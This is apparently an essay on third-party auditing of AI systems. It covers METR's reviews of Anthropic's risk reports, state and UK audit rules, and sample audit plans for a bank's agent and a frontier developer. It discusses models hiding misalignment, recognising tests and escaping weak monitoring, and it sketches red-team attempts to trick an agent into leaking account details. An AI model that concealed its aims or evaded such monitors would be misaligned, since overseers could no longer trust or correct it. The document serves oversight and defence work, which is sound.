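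A safety case can fail because the argument omits a danger or because the evidence is too weak for the claim. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found both faults in part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Some of its evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found that the argument omitted the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

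METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A bare "pass" would not have shown whether the argument for this probably true conclusion was sound or poor.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

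Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a more developed safety case on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The case has eight claims. In some, Anthropic argues that the danger is unlikely to exist, for example that models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. In others, it argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some misalignment existed. Another claim is that the analysis of possible dangers is sufficient. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

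This kind of structure is stronger than a simple chain, in which one false claim ruins the argument, because the safeguards act as a second line of defence. But combining evidence helps less when the sources share errors. Anthropic bases the claim about unknown misalignment on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Suppose two of these sources each reduce the odds of misalignment by a factor of five. Together they reduce the odds by a factor of 25 if their errors are unrelated, but perhaps by only five if a model that hides its aims would fool both.

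In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

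They could not rule out misalignment itself, and called the report "far from adequate" for doing so with confidence. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

How long reviewers' agreement that a model is low risk remains valid depends on their reasons. If the risk is low because the model cannot yet do enough damage, a more capable model needs a new assessment even if the safeguards have not changed. If the reviewers had trusted the safeguards instead, their conclusion might have held after an upgrade. A certificate that stated only "independent review confirms low risk" would omit the reason for that conclusion, which is the most useful finding.

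The review was also a limited audit. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the argument without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers report only minor changes, none of which affected their conclusions.

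METR had much more access, including to extensive non-public data, when it later reviewed a different section, on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but under improved terms METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information.

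In October Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is nevertheless too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority is the most serious, because more staff or stricter conflict rules would not fix it. However, METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, which an evaluator chosen only for its leniency would be unlikely to do.

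### What governments now ask for

In the United States, the most prominent commitments are voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord in September 2026 that included outside assessment but set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they have since agreed:

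| By | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

The accord sets no date by which auditors must finish, so a company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract, even if the audit takes years. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from formal qualifications, but the accord does leave these questions open.

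*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, describes 2026 laws in Illinois, California and Virginia, some of which the group helped to shape. Illinois requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access and the publication of results. California is convening working groups to write standards for auditors, and a separate law creates a public register and bans unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether and how to license auditors. A state that required audits, as Illinois does, without controlling who can offer them, as California is trying to do, might get many poor audits.

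The UK has concentrated on those who assess AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three options: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use (such as a method for auditing bias), and accrediting their firms. It favours starting with individual professionals, and considers the market too immature to get the full benefit of the other two options. Certifying AI products was outside its scope.

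Certifying people before processes is sensible when methods are changing, because a skilled auditor can adopt a better test quickly, whereas a certified process may be hard to update. But a professional qualification does not show how many defects its holder finds. The examination could include planted defects, so that employers and buyers would know how many each candidate found. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the work on professionalisation. BCS has relevant expertise, but a body that may later certify people should not be the only one deciding how hard the examination is.

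### Cost, secrecy and immature science

A supplier with ten employees cannot pay $300,000 for a level 1 audit. Even cheaper schemes can exclude small firms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites a survey that found certification under the Common Criteria, an international security standard, took six months to a year on average and cost so much that many firms opted out. Buyers can split the cost of an audit. If 50 banks that use the same agent share a $300,000 audit, each pays $6,000, although each still has to test its own instructions, data and connections.

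Money cannot quickly solve the shortage of auditors. The UK had over 524 companies selling AI assurance in 2024, but independent assessors were a fairly small part of the market, and firms struggled to find people who understood machine learning, law and standards. The existing certifications were hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by the UK's national accreditation body. If a government makes audits compulsory faster than auditors can learn the work, developers will probably get their certificates from whoever is available. The government could avoid this by first requiring audits only for the few developers whose failures could do the most damage.

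Secrecy is harder to weigh because some of it is justified. A detailed description of how a model helped plan an attack could help the next attacker, and a competitor could copy a disclosed training method. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors inspect such material on company premises or in secure computing environments. This protects the secret, but everyone else must rely on the auditor's judgement. A useful minimum is to publish whether withheld material affected the conclusion, as METR now can. Having a second auditor see the same material would be better still.

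Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature when the danger is losing control of AI. There are no settled ways to measure that danger, and companies' claims are often too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check the reasoning and judge the evaluators too. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology similarly worries that certifying methods too early could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

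This argument is strong against a certificate that a model will not escape human control, but much weaker against one about leaked account details, because the bank can define a leak, count leaks and compare the count with later complaints. An auditor can already verify some narrow facts about a frontier developer, such as whether it ran the tests it reported. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, from the US digital rights group CDT, warns that evaluations that measure what assessors intend are notoriously difficult to build. That is a reason to certify narrow facts and leave the broad question of risk to published investigations.

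Narrow certificates are also cheap and, like New York's bias audits of hiring tools, easy to check and compare. Suppose 1,000 suppliers together cause 10,000 harms a year, and a regulator has $5 million to spend. A certificate costs $5,000 and prevents 10% of a supplier's harms, while a deep audit costs $500,000 and prevents 40%. Certificates for everyone would prevent 1,000 harms. Ten deep audits would prevent only 40 if every supplier caused the same number of harms, but 2,000 if the ten largest suppliers caused half of them. These figures are invented, but they show why cheap certificates for everyone suit a market with many similar suppliers, and deep audits suit a few very influential developers.

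Companies may treat a minimum standard as proof of safety. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A law can limit this risk by stating that a certificate is no defence when someone suffers harm it did not cover.

### A plan for buying a customer-service agent

Suppose a smaller bank expects 20,000 conversations a day with an agent that can look up balances and block lost cards. The bank chooses and pays the assessor, so the assessor has no reason to please the supplier. The bank starts with the cheap steps that could end the process.

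1. The bank codes last year's complaints and asks 30 customers to try the agent with invented accounts. If a kind of problem affects one customer in ten, at least one of the 30 will meet it about 96% of the time. If the last ten customers reveal a serious problem that the first 20 did not, the bank recruits ten more. It then settles which harms the test will cover.
2. An inspector checks that separate software controls which records the agent can open, logs in as one customer and tries to reach another's account. A single success stops the process until the supplier repairs the fault.
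3. Two specialists spend a week trying to trick the agent into revealing account details. An attack that a second person can repeat is a failure. If they find none, the bank reports the time they spent and claims no failure rate for attackers.
4. The assessor replays 800,000 randomly chosen conversations from the past quarter with invented accounts, and stops at the third confirmed leak. A grading model flags possible leaks for people to check.
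5. The bank opens the service to 5% of its customers for a month, sends unannounced test messages through the ordinary interface and has staff look for leaks. If they confirm 11 or more leaks in any 30 days after the full release, the bank suspends the agent.

The fourth step allows two leaks and still supports an upper limit of 1 leak in 100,000 conversations at 95% confidence, even if the grader catches only 80% of leaks. At the speed and false-alarm rate used in the earlier examples, the run takes just under three days and produces about 800 false alarms for people to read. An agent that leaks once in a million conversations would fail this step less than 5% of the time.

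After a repair, the fourth step starts again with new conversations, up to three attempts in all. If the repairs had no effect, an agent with a leak rate of 1 in 100,000 would have at most about a 14% chance of passing at least one of the three attempts, so the certificate has to include the number of attempts.

The threshold in the fifth step allows for chance. A system leaking at the certified limit would average six leaks in 30 days and would have 11 or more about 4% of the time. The bank should also investigate each leak as it happens, and regularly plant test leaks to learn how many its monitoring misses.

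A bank can already buy part of this work. Desai describes a joint product from the American accountants' body and AIUC that combines a review of a supplier's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. A bank that accepts it should still check the number of trials and run the second and fifth steps itself, because those steps depend on the bank's own systems.

If the agent passes on its first attempt with two leaks, the certificate could state:

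> We tested version 4.2 of the agent, in the configuration listed in Annex A, by replaying 800,000 conversations drawn at random from the bank's logs for October to December 2026. On the first attempt, we detected two disclosures of another customer's account details. For that version and configuration, this supports a disclosure rate below 1 in 100,000 such conversations, with 95% confidence, if our grader catches at least 80% of disclosures and the agent behaves the same when it suspects a test.

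The certificate would expire after three months, or earlier if the supplier changed the model, its tools or its access to data.

### A plan for regulating a frontier developer

The regulator cannot certify that a frontier model is safe, but it can order a level 2 audit of the developer's safety case and publish the result. It assigns an auditor from a register and pays the auditor from a levy on developers, for the reasons shown in the Gujarat trial. The auditor has access by law rather than by the developer's permission. The regulator can also apply one set of tests to every developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a useful precedent, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally.

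1. In the first two weeks, the developer lists all its models, including those that only its staff use, and any contractors that build its tests. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests from a single outside partner, according to Anthropic. If the developer withholds something without good reason, the auditor treats the claims that depend on it as unsupported.
2. The developer submits its safety case. Before running any tests, the auditors write down what result would make them reject each main claim, and look for dangers that the argument leaves out.
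3. If the case relies on limited capabilities, the auditors test those next, using versions without safeguards. A model that exceeds the stated limit ends the audit of that case, and the developer has to submit a new one.
4. The auditors choose 29 of the developer's reported evaluations at random and repeat them. If a tenth of the reported results were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Any important discrepancy obliges the auditors to repeat every evaluation behind the affected claim.
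5. Without warning the monitoring team, the auditors plant 50 simulated incidents in the developer's internal records. The monitoring passes if it catches at least 45. A system that catches 80% of such incidents would pass only about 5% of the time, and one that catches 95% would pass about 96% of the time.
6. The auditors interview staff and compare the tested models with the ones in use.

If the auditors find a danger that could cause serious harm soon, they tell the regulator the same day, and the regulator can restrict the model while the audit continues. Otherwise, they publish their findings after six months, even if the developer hasn't answered every question. The White House accord has no such deadline. A new frontier model or a serious incident triggers another review of the affected claims, and the regulator repeats the full audit every year.

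If the developer's monitoring catches 46 planted incidents and the other steps reveal no serious problem, the certificate could state:

> Between 1 March and 31 August 2027, with the access listed in Annex A, we repeated 29 randomly chosen evaluations with consistent results, and the developer's monitoring caught 46 of 50 planted incidents. We agree that the catastrophic risk from the models in Annex B is low, mainly because their capabilities are limited. However, we cannot rule out misalignment that our tests would miss or deliberate concealment by the developer.
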